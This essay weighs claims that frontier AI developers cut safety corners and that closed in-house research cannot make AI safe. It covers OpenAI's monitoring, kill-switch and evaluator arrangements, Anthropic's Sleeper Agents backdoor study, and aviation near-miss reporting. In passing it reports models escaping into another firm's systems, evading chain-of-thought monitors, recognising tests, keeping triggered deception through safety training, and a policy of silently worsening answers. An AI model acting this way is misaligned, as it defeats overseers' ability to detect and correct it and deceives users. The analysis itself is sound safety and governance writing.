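# Safety shortcuts at large AI developers, and whether research concentrated inside them can make AI safe

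## What is being claimed, and how safety work is done at a large AI developer

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. The best known of these large developers, or labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They also do safety research, in which they try to find out whether AI systems will cause serious harm and to prevent it. The harms that concern them include cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that act against the intentions of the people running them.

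Critics make two claims about safety work at large AI developers. The shortcut claim is that developers skip, shorten or postpone safety work to keep up with rivals. The closed-research claim is that a few thousand people inside these companies cannot make advanced AI safe, however well they work. Their research is siloed: its methods, results or models stay inside one company, so outsiders can't check them or build on them.

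Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a developer's policy sets aside four weeks to test whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Managers cut this to one week because a rival is about to launch, and the team misses a danger that the full test would have caught. The shortcut claim is then true of that company, but the closed-research claim is false, since its own staff could have found the danger. Now suppose the managers allow all four weeks, but the test has a flaw that nobody on the team sees and that a university virologist would have spotted quickly. The closed-research claim is then true, but the shortcut claim is false. Both claims are true if managers cut short a flawed test, and neither is true if a sound test runs its full length.

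So evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other, and the remedies differ. Audits and penalties can make a company run its four weeks, but they don't correct a blind spot that all its staff share. Publishing the method might correct the blind spot, but it would not stop a manager from cutting the schedule.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged safety shortcuts. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". Andy Konwinski argues against closed research in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He grants that many lab leaders are thoughtful and serious, so his argument does not depend on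 anyone cutting corners.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training in September as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious company would not lose ground. This concession supports the critics' point that caution can set a company back, but it does not show that OpenAI has taken safety shortcuts.

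### One model, from training to everyday use

Judging whether a company has skipped a safety step requires knowing what its steps are. OpenAI described its own in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) is a long Japanese summary of that post. OpenAI published the post some months after its models broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Because the post is the company's own account, it is good evidence of what OpenAI treats as necessary but weaker evidence of what its staff do when a deadline is close.

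The steps are based on a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model qualified because, given suitable tools and access, it can discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction.

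At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee and the full board can together delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

In training, a model first learns to predict text (pre-training) and then practises tasks while the developer's software rewards good attempts (reinforcement learning). OpenAI says nobody can yet rely on alignment (the model behaving as its developers intend) alone during training, so it uses containment and monitoring. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models look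 for ways out.

Developers monitor models for misbehaviour partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Cheating is easier to catch when the model writes out its plan. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August. If an alert suggests that a model has breached a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

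*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system used to stop research jobs. Each job has an identity number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job's number still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system ends the job, that permission is withdrawn, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

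The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, though, and making that decision can take longer. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, its monitors flagged a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, and a person began looking three minutes later. Halting the work still took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

Every research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described matching those industries' rigour as a goal, so the cases the company approves today are probably much less thorough than an aircraft maker's.

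The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model before or without a public release. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage, and it describes the move to internal deployment as a large change in risk. The model leaves the sandbox and can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Beforehand, staff test whether the model gets around restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor, partly by replaying recorded sessions from the company's coding assistant. Afterwards, OpenAI monitors everything the model produces, especially for attempts to send data out of the company.

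OpenAI has withdrawn a model at this stage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed kinds of failure that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests based on the failures and later put the model back into use.

Before a public release the testing widens. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods:

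- fixed sets of tasks that probe known failures, such as misleading users or exceeding permissions;
- observation of what models do during training and in real internal work;
- auditor agents, AI systems that keep changing a task until the model under test misbehaves.

Testing, monitoring and observation all have weaknesses. Models increasingly recognise artificial tests, monitors miss some problems, and rare failures may appear only after long observation.

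OpenAI publishes the results in a system card (also called a model card), a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks that is released with the model. A card can include unwelcome findings. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for two other dangers. It also reported that the model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. But the developer writes its own card and chooses what to include.

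That is one reason for using outside evaluators, organisations independent of the developer that test its models or examine its practices. The UK AI Security Institute is one. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four others: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the agreements but listed their limits: the evaluators cannot read Slack, OpenAI restricts whom they may talk to, and none of the four is checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The evaluators produce reports, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release.

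How much a developer can do after release depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI runs its frontier models on servers it controls, so it can watch for misuse and switch a model off. AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for people using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or trying to copy it illicitly, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies are out, the developer cannot monitor them or switch them off, so it cannot use monitoring to make up for testing it skipped before release.

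Everyone in this account with the power to stop a model works for OpenAI or sits on its board. American state law does little to change this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it regularly to a state office. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, those reports are confidential, the law sets no minimum standard for the practices they describe, and the governor cannot force a company to act on them. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but they will check whether a company follows its safety plan, not whether the plan is any good.

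### Where Anthropic and Google differ

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar main elements across developers' policies: tests at stated times, some form of internal and external oversight, and conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before safeguards are in place. METR adds that each policy reflects its own approach to risk. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets its own thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The policies also provide for their own revision, so a company can later change or drop its conditions for halting development.

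Anthropic has promised more outside scrutiny than OpenAI, pledging to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI paused training in August and September after security incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the pre-training of new models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any incident. Deliberately limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up is called pacing.

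### What counts as a safety shortcut

To call something a shortcut is to accuse someone, so the word needs a test. A developer has taken a safety shortcut if three things are true:

1. The developer, its published policy or the law treated a safety step as needed.
2. The developer skipped, shortened or postponed that step.
3. It did so to save time or money, or to keep up with a rival.

OpenAI's thirty-minute rule can illustrate how a shortcut differs from a mistake or a disagreement about safety. If the team cannot show that an alert is false but lets the training run continue because it is already behind schedule, that is a shortcut. If the run continues because the alert went to the wrong inbox, the consequences may be just as bad, but it is a mistake because nobody traded safety for speed. A critic might also think that thirty minutes is far too long and that every run should stop at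 the first alert. That is a disagreement about what safety requires, not evidence of a shortcut, because OpenAI never accepted the stricter rule.

Real cases can be sorted the same way, though less neatly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn a model from internal use. The model had been through the tests that existed at the time, but those tests were not good enough, which the published account suggests was a gap in knowledge. People disagreed about what to do next. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praised the pause but rejected the idea that a company can indefinitely monitor models that keep trying to get round their restrictions.

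Access for outside evaluators is a harder case. In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access, but the November agreements fall well short of that. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why they were haggling with auditors over access Altman had already promised. According to the account Zvi quotes, nobody had a good answer. The first two conditions seem to be met. On the third, OpenAI cites security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments, while the fired researchers object that the terms make it easy to hide things. Neither explanation involves time, money or rivalry, so the case remains unproven by this test.

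The first condition also misses a good deal. Because the law requires so little, developers set most of the standards themselves, and a company that commits to few safety steps has few to skip. Loose wording has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's life, which makes it hard to show that an assessment was skipped. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The UK government's paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offers a partial outside check, because it lists practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, that many leading companies publicly committed to in July 2023. Even so, a count of shortcuts will tend to make the companies with the weakest policies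 look safer than they are.

Motive is harder to establish than either of the other conditions. Developers certainly have reasons to cut safety steps. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and said that securing its research environments had brought significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security. But having a reason to cut a step does not show that anyone cut it. The evidence that would settle this is mostly in internal messages and what staff remember, and outsiders learn of it when someone leaves and talks or a court orders a company to hand over its records.

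## The case that a few closed companies cannot make AI safe

The closed-research claim does not depend on leaked messages or court records. It rests on an argument about how a field finds its mistakes, which has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do enormous harm, possibly including human extinction.
2. People find the mistakes in a difficult technology when many independent critics can examine it.
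3. The best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers are now inside a few companies, which decide who else may look.
4. Those companies profit from speed, so their own staff cannot fully stand in for independent critics.

The argument rests mainly on the second and third premises. If outside critics find mistakes and companies keep those critics away, some mistakes will survive. The first premise is the reason such mistakes matter more in AI than in a phone app, and the fourth is a reply to the objection that a company can hire its own critics.

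Strictly speaking, the premises show that even if closed companies made AI safe, neither they nor anyone else would have much reason to be confident of it. They don't show that the companies *cannot* do it, just as a mathematician who shows her proof to nobody may still have proved the theorem. But if the first premise is right, lacking that confidence is a bad position to be in.

### Why critics accept the premises

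Much of the support for the first premise comes from the companies' own staff. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

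AI Impacts ran a larger survey in December 2024, which asked about the chance of extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power. The 1,489 people who answered gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18%. SMARTmania notes that only about a tenth of those contacted responded, so worried researchers may be overrepresented.

All of these figures are personal judgements, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the real number. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) think the incidents so far call for tighter oversight, not panic. But the argument doesn't depend on the probability being 50%, or even 10%. It requires only that an undiscovered mistake would cause very serious harm. The experts' call for more oversight is consistent with that.

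Andy Konwinski supports the second premise with the slogan "Safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Asawa and Gonzalez, two academics who thank Konwinski for comments on their draft, make a more qualified case in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026). They accept that society would have gained nothing from publishing every detail of how to build a nuclear weapon, but point out that enough independent scientists understood the underlying physics to warn the public and push back on government policy. They think AI is already worse off in this respect, because fewer and fewer people outside the companies know how the most capable systems are made or what they can do.

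The third premise is partly about money and partly about permission. Konwinski writes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities behind many of the field's founding ideas can barely get access to the systems built on them. In the summer of 2026, researchers criticised Anthropic for a policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

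Outside evaluators reduce the companies' control a little. Asawa and Gonzalez reply that the companies still choose which evaluators get access, what they may study and how much the public hears about it. OpenAI's November agreements came five months after they wrote this and have made their premise less true, though not false.

As for the fourth premise, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports possible valuations of more than $1 trillion for OpenAI and close to $2 trillion for Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic has said it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Whether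 competition makes developers less careful is a separate question, with its own models and evidence.

Asawa and Gonzalez see a further conflict of interest, which applies even to careful companies. A developer that warns about dangerous AI may be sincere, but its warning can also help bring in rules that keep competitors out. Policymakers trying to judge the developer's motives have few independent experts to ask, because most people who understand the technology work for the developers.

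### A research commons or a slowdown

People who accept these premises disagree about what to do. Advocates of open science generally want more people to be able to work on frontier AI, while many worried current and former employees of these companies want frontier development to slow down.

Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, belongs to the first group. His research commons would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them state-of-the-art models, frontier-scale computing power and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. The day before he published his essay, he attended Open Frontier, a meeting of academic and industry scientists who work on open AI. He says the attendees resolved to create such a commons. He does not name a sum, a funder or a host in the essay.

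His historical model is the internet. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let any network talk to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it, while telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to build something closed. The comparison is good evidence that openness can produce new industries, but much weaker evidence about safety, since the early internet protocols had little built-in security and engineers have been adding it ever since.

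Asawa and Gonzalez want something similar but are warier of open-weight models, which they do not think solve the problem because no one keeps much control over them after release. They propose permanent public-interest institutions that would train researchers, advise governments and share knowledge selectively. For example, trusted outsiders might study the inner workings of a company's model over a secure connection, under rules that the company did not write and could not revoke. They compare this with patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in return for publishing how the invention works.

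The second group became much more visible in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and they therefore had to be the first to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Coxon thought recent incidents had made it more achievable for American developers to agree on the pace of development, but that preventing a global race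 might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Coxon described pressure to race, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so a post that damaged both companies was, if anything, against his financial interest.

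Three weeks later, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former staff on a site called frominside.ai. Reuters spoke to some of them for a report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said developers should be taking very careful steps but were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

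Rosie Campbell's complaint comes closest to the claim about closed research. She said that OpenAI was becoming more siloed, and its direction harder to influence, before she left in 2024. She seems to mean that the company's own teams were sharing less with each other. If so, even critics inside OpenAI could see only part of the work, which would strengthen the fourth premise. But her account is one person's memory of a company that has changed a great deal in two years.

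The interviews are weak evidence of how common such views are. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say. Palisade acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented, and it had released only 12 of the 22 interviews by the time of SMARTmania's report. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, since a lab pays her salary. A July letter described by Nolan is better evidence that the concern is widespread. In it, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

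The staff who speak out don't agree on a plan either. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* complains, fairly, that the interviews describe the danger well but offer no shared solution. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda shares the critics' fear but stays at Google DeepMind, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risks. His view that safety research inside a large developer is worth doing is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the claim that a few closed companies "cannot" make AI safe.

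Irving wants companies to "just slow down", and told Reuters that they exaggerate how far the problem is only one of coordination. But when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked him whether one company should slow down alone, he said "I think that's hard", and added that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough. I think these remarks are compatible if coordination is difficult but involves very few people, and that small number would also make it a poor excuse for not slowing down.

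Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, has gone nearly as far. Speaking only for himself, he argued in his November lectures that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance needed to brake later. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also list transparency and shared safety standards among the measures to start immediately.

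The two programmes can conflict. If the commons existed and was about to train a frontier model when governments adopted the temporary ban Coxon has in mind, the ban would stop the commons along with everyone else. If instead the heads of the largest companies agreed among themselves to slow down, and to deny powerful models to anyone who wouldn't, Irving would have his ten people. But a handful of private companies would then be deciding who may work at the frontier, which is what Konwinski warns about.

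Outsiders could study existing models in depth without training stronger ones, and neither Asawa and Gonzalez nor supporters of a slowdown have an obvious reason to object. But Asawa and Gonzalez also want their institutions to advance AI capabilities, which supporters of a slowdown would resist.

### What made flying safer

Much of Konwinski's argument depends on a single sentence appealing to medicine and aviation. Aviation's system for reporting near misses is a good test of that appeal, because it began with a warning that stayed inside one company.

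On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had understood their clearance to approach the airport as permission to descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

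Critics of siloed research fear something close to this. A competent company found a hazard, told its own staff and left everyone else exposed, without acting in bad faith or deciding to trade safety for speed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that can demand evidence, investigated the crash. It blamed the crew's early descent but also criticised the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had known for years that pilots and controllers understood the wording differently. The FAA changed its procedures and made airlines install alarms that warn crews when they are too close to the ground.

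The FAA also set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running it. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts may call back with questions, and then they remove anything that could identify the sender. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard and add reports to a database that anyone can search. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

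Aviation safety relied on both openness and compulsion. Compulsory investigations established why aircraft had crashed, and regulators made every airline act on the findings. Voluntary reports revealed near misses, most of which investigators would otherwise never have heard about. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the later fall in accidents, because engines, navigation and training were improving at the same time.

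The aviation example supports only part of Konwinski's case. The findings were open, but participation was not open in his sense. Most reports came from aviation professionals, and outsiders did not need to build their own airliners to make flying safer. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a neutral body that collects reports of near misses from staff at every developer, protects the people who report them and publishes the lessons, alongside investigators with legal powers. That would cost far less than a research commons. The medical comparison also supports outside scrutiny more than open development. As Asawa and Gonzalez describe it, private companies develop drugs and vaccines, and regulators, advisory bodies and outside researchers take part in approving them.

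However, compulsion requires independent expertise, which partly restores the case for a commons. Investigators can't do their job well if they have to ask the manufacturer what went wrong. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that AI regulation will fail for this reason if almost everyone who understands frontier training works for the companies. A public institution that trained such experts would be useful even if it never built a competitive model.

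The comparison with airlines also has serious limits. Airlines fly similar aircraft on the same routes for years, so learning from a near miss can prevent a later crash. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in a new way. If the worst fears behind the first premise are right, there may also be nobody left to investigate an AI accident.

### Money, and one more competitor

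Konwinski concedes that even a well-resourced commons will not match the budgets of the largest companies, but he argues that scarcity can push researchers towards new architectures, alignment techniques and tests that richer companies overlook. That is plausible for some work, since a small team with modest equipment might find a mathematical result about training or a better way to detect deception.

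The argument is less convincing for dangers that appear only in the most capable models. If the commons can afford only weaker models, its researchers may never see the behaviour they most need to study. They would then have to ask the companies for access, which is the dependence the commons was supposed to end. In his essay, Konwinski wants "a heavyweight contender" with the resources to compete, but he also says the goal is not to recreate the frontier labs.

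Asawa and Gonzalez admit that their proposal may sound familiar, since some of today's frontier developers arguably also began as institutions for the public benefit. The cost of the research then pushed those organisations into creating for-profit entities, which produced the present conflicts of interest. To avoid this, Asawa and Gonzalez propose permanent backing from government, industry and philanthropy. That might work, but the cost grows as the frontier advances, and funders who can withdraw their money have influence too. Money from the large developers would be especially awkward, because it would be funding their critics.

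If the commons did train models as good as OpenAI's, it would create a different problem by giving OpenAI one more rival. The commons would put pressure on OpenAI even without shareholders, because a company feels pressure when someone else might get there first. According to the critics' fourth premise, that pressure helps make closed companies untrustworthy. Konwinski does not address this, and he counts the lack of a "truly competitive market" among today's problems.

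A commons could avoid the problem by promising not to advance the frontier and spending its money on testing and understanding existing models. I think this is the most defensible version of the proposal, though it is much smaller than the one Konwinski describes. It would also leave researchers dependent on the companies for access to the models, unless a law required the companies to provide it.

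## The case that safety research belongs inside the largest developers

Defenders of the large developers start from this same problem of access. They argue that if outsiders need a company's permission to study the strongest models, people who worry about safety should be among those building the models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founding text of this position, gives the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason the company exists.

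Defenders make five arguments. First, some failures appear only in the most capable models. Second, experiments on those models cost more than most institutions can pay. Third, a developer can apply findings directly in training. Fourth, somebody has to guard dangerous knowledge and the models themselves. Fifth, a careful company at the front can set standards that its rivals copy. This last argument is a prediction that can be tested against how other companies have behaved since 2023.

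### Failures that weaker models don't have

Anthropic granted in 2023 that safety research might, in principle, need only small models, but it doubted this for several reasons. The problems that worried it most, such as an AI system strategically deceiving people, might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model to test. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges, so the systems must be able to argue. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

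Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now puts this more strongly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In June he had given an example, Claude Mythos Preview, which persuaded him that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity. The failures that led OpenAI to withdraw a model from internal use are another example.

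The comparison with bacteria goes too far, though. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger set out to build a deceptive version of Claude, with an innocent public goal and a private goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. In January 2024 he and his colleagues published a related experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models they tried. Researchers did learn something about deception from the models of that period, but the effect of size supports Anthropic's main point.

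None of this requires the researcher to be on the company's payroll. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic invited METR, an outside organization, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could make that estimate because Anthropic gave it access.

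### Experiments few others can pay for

The cost of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal activity means, rises quickly. In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers reported that they had found millions of features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then on sale. They had not found all of them, and Anthropic estimated that finding the full set with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. A university that can't afford to train such a model couldn't afford the full search either.

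But a company can pay for an expensive experiment and then give the results away. Google DeepMind did this two months later with Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 tools for finding features in its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Making the tools took about 15% as much computing power as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, but researchers with modest equipment could use them without repeating that work. Cost is therefore a good reason for large developers to run some experiments, but a poor reason to keep the results private. However, Gemma 2 was much weaker than the best models of its day, so the release gave outside researchers only a partial view of the frontier.

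### From a finding to a trained model

Anthropic argued in 2023 that research alone was not enough, and that someone had to build an organisation that could quickly put the latest safety findings into real systems. One good example is Constitutional AI, a method it had published the previous December. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written set of principles, and the developer then trains it on the improved answers. An academic could have invented this method, but only a developer could decide to release a model trained that way to the public.

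Writing the principles has since become a job in itself. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character and constitution, after nearly seven years at a grant-maker where he had studied the risks of advanced AI. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, the constitution is now 23,000 words long and rules out even white lies. Someone outside the company could write a better constitution but would have no way to get a frontier model trained on it.

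Joe Benton, by contrast, announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was leaving to join METR. He says competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Carlsmith and Benton could both be right. A company may need good ideas about how its model should behave and someone it does not employ to check what it does.

Research inside a large developer can quickly reach training, but this works best for findings that improve the product. Managers have good reason to use a method that makes a model more honest, because customers benefit. They have less reason to act on a finding that the company should not train its next model at all, because the company could lose its place at the frontier.

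Anthropic did plan for such findings. Its 2023 text sets out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the company's role would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". Anthropic said it should act as though this scenario might be the real one unless it had sufficient evidence against it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still says that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, though the company itself would make that decision.

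### Guarding models and dangerous knowledge

Publishing everything would be reckless if some of it helped people build weapons. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily strip out its safeguards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in December 2025, and its system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but a later one might be, and nobody could recall it once it was released.

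Anthropic has withheld some of its work from the beginning. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, and it generally does not publish research meant to make models more capable. It also held Mythos back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

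However, a developer's size does not guarantee good security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to raise the security of the weights (the trained parameters) and the model's alignment above their standard at the time. That is a responsible reason for a delay, but also an admission that the existing protection was not good enough for the next model. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders cannot confirm the delay because they never saw the original schedule.

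Guarding knowledge can also protect a business. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Anthropic restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI because it feared helping others build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. The fear is reasonable, but a company that cared only about market share would want the same restriction. Governments have kept nuclear secrets in national laboratories for decades, so the need to guard dangerous knowledge does not show that a for-profit company should be the one guarding it.

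### Whether rivals copy a careful leader

Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, his published notes on Anthropic's founding text, that the text discussed neither the incentives the company faced nor whether other labs would take any notice of its safety work.

Amodei now has an answer, which he calls the Race to the Top. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and they can come under pressure to match its practices. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

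Safety frameworks offer a better test because each has a publication date. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. The other four developers followed at very different speeds.

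| Developer | First framework | Delay | How close to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months | Close. It rated each danger on four levels and barred release or further development above set levels. |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months | Fairly close. It set thresholds and regular tests, but planned to have them fully in place only by early 2025. |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 months | Looser. It would stop work on a model at its critical level, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. |
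| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 months | Loosest. The draft covered only future models that were not yet in development. |

OpenAI's speed fits Amodei's account. But METR, then called ARC Evals, was also promoting policies of this kind, and the British government asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. A deadline agreed with governments seems to explain the slower companies' policies better than Amodei's account does, though Anthropic may have supplied the template. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within the ten days before it opened.

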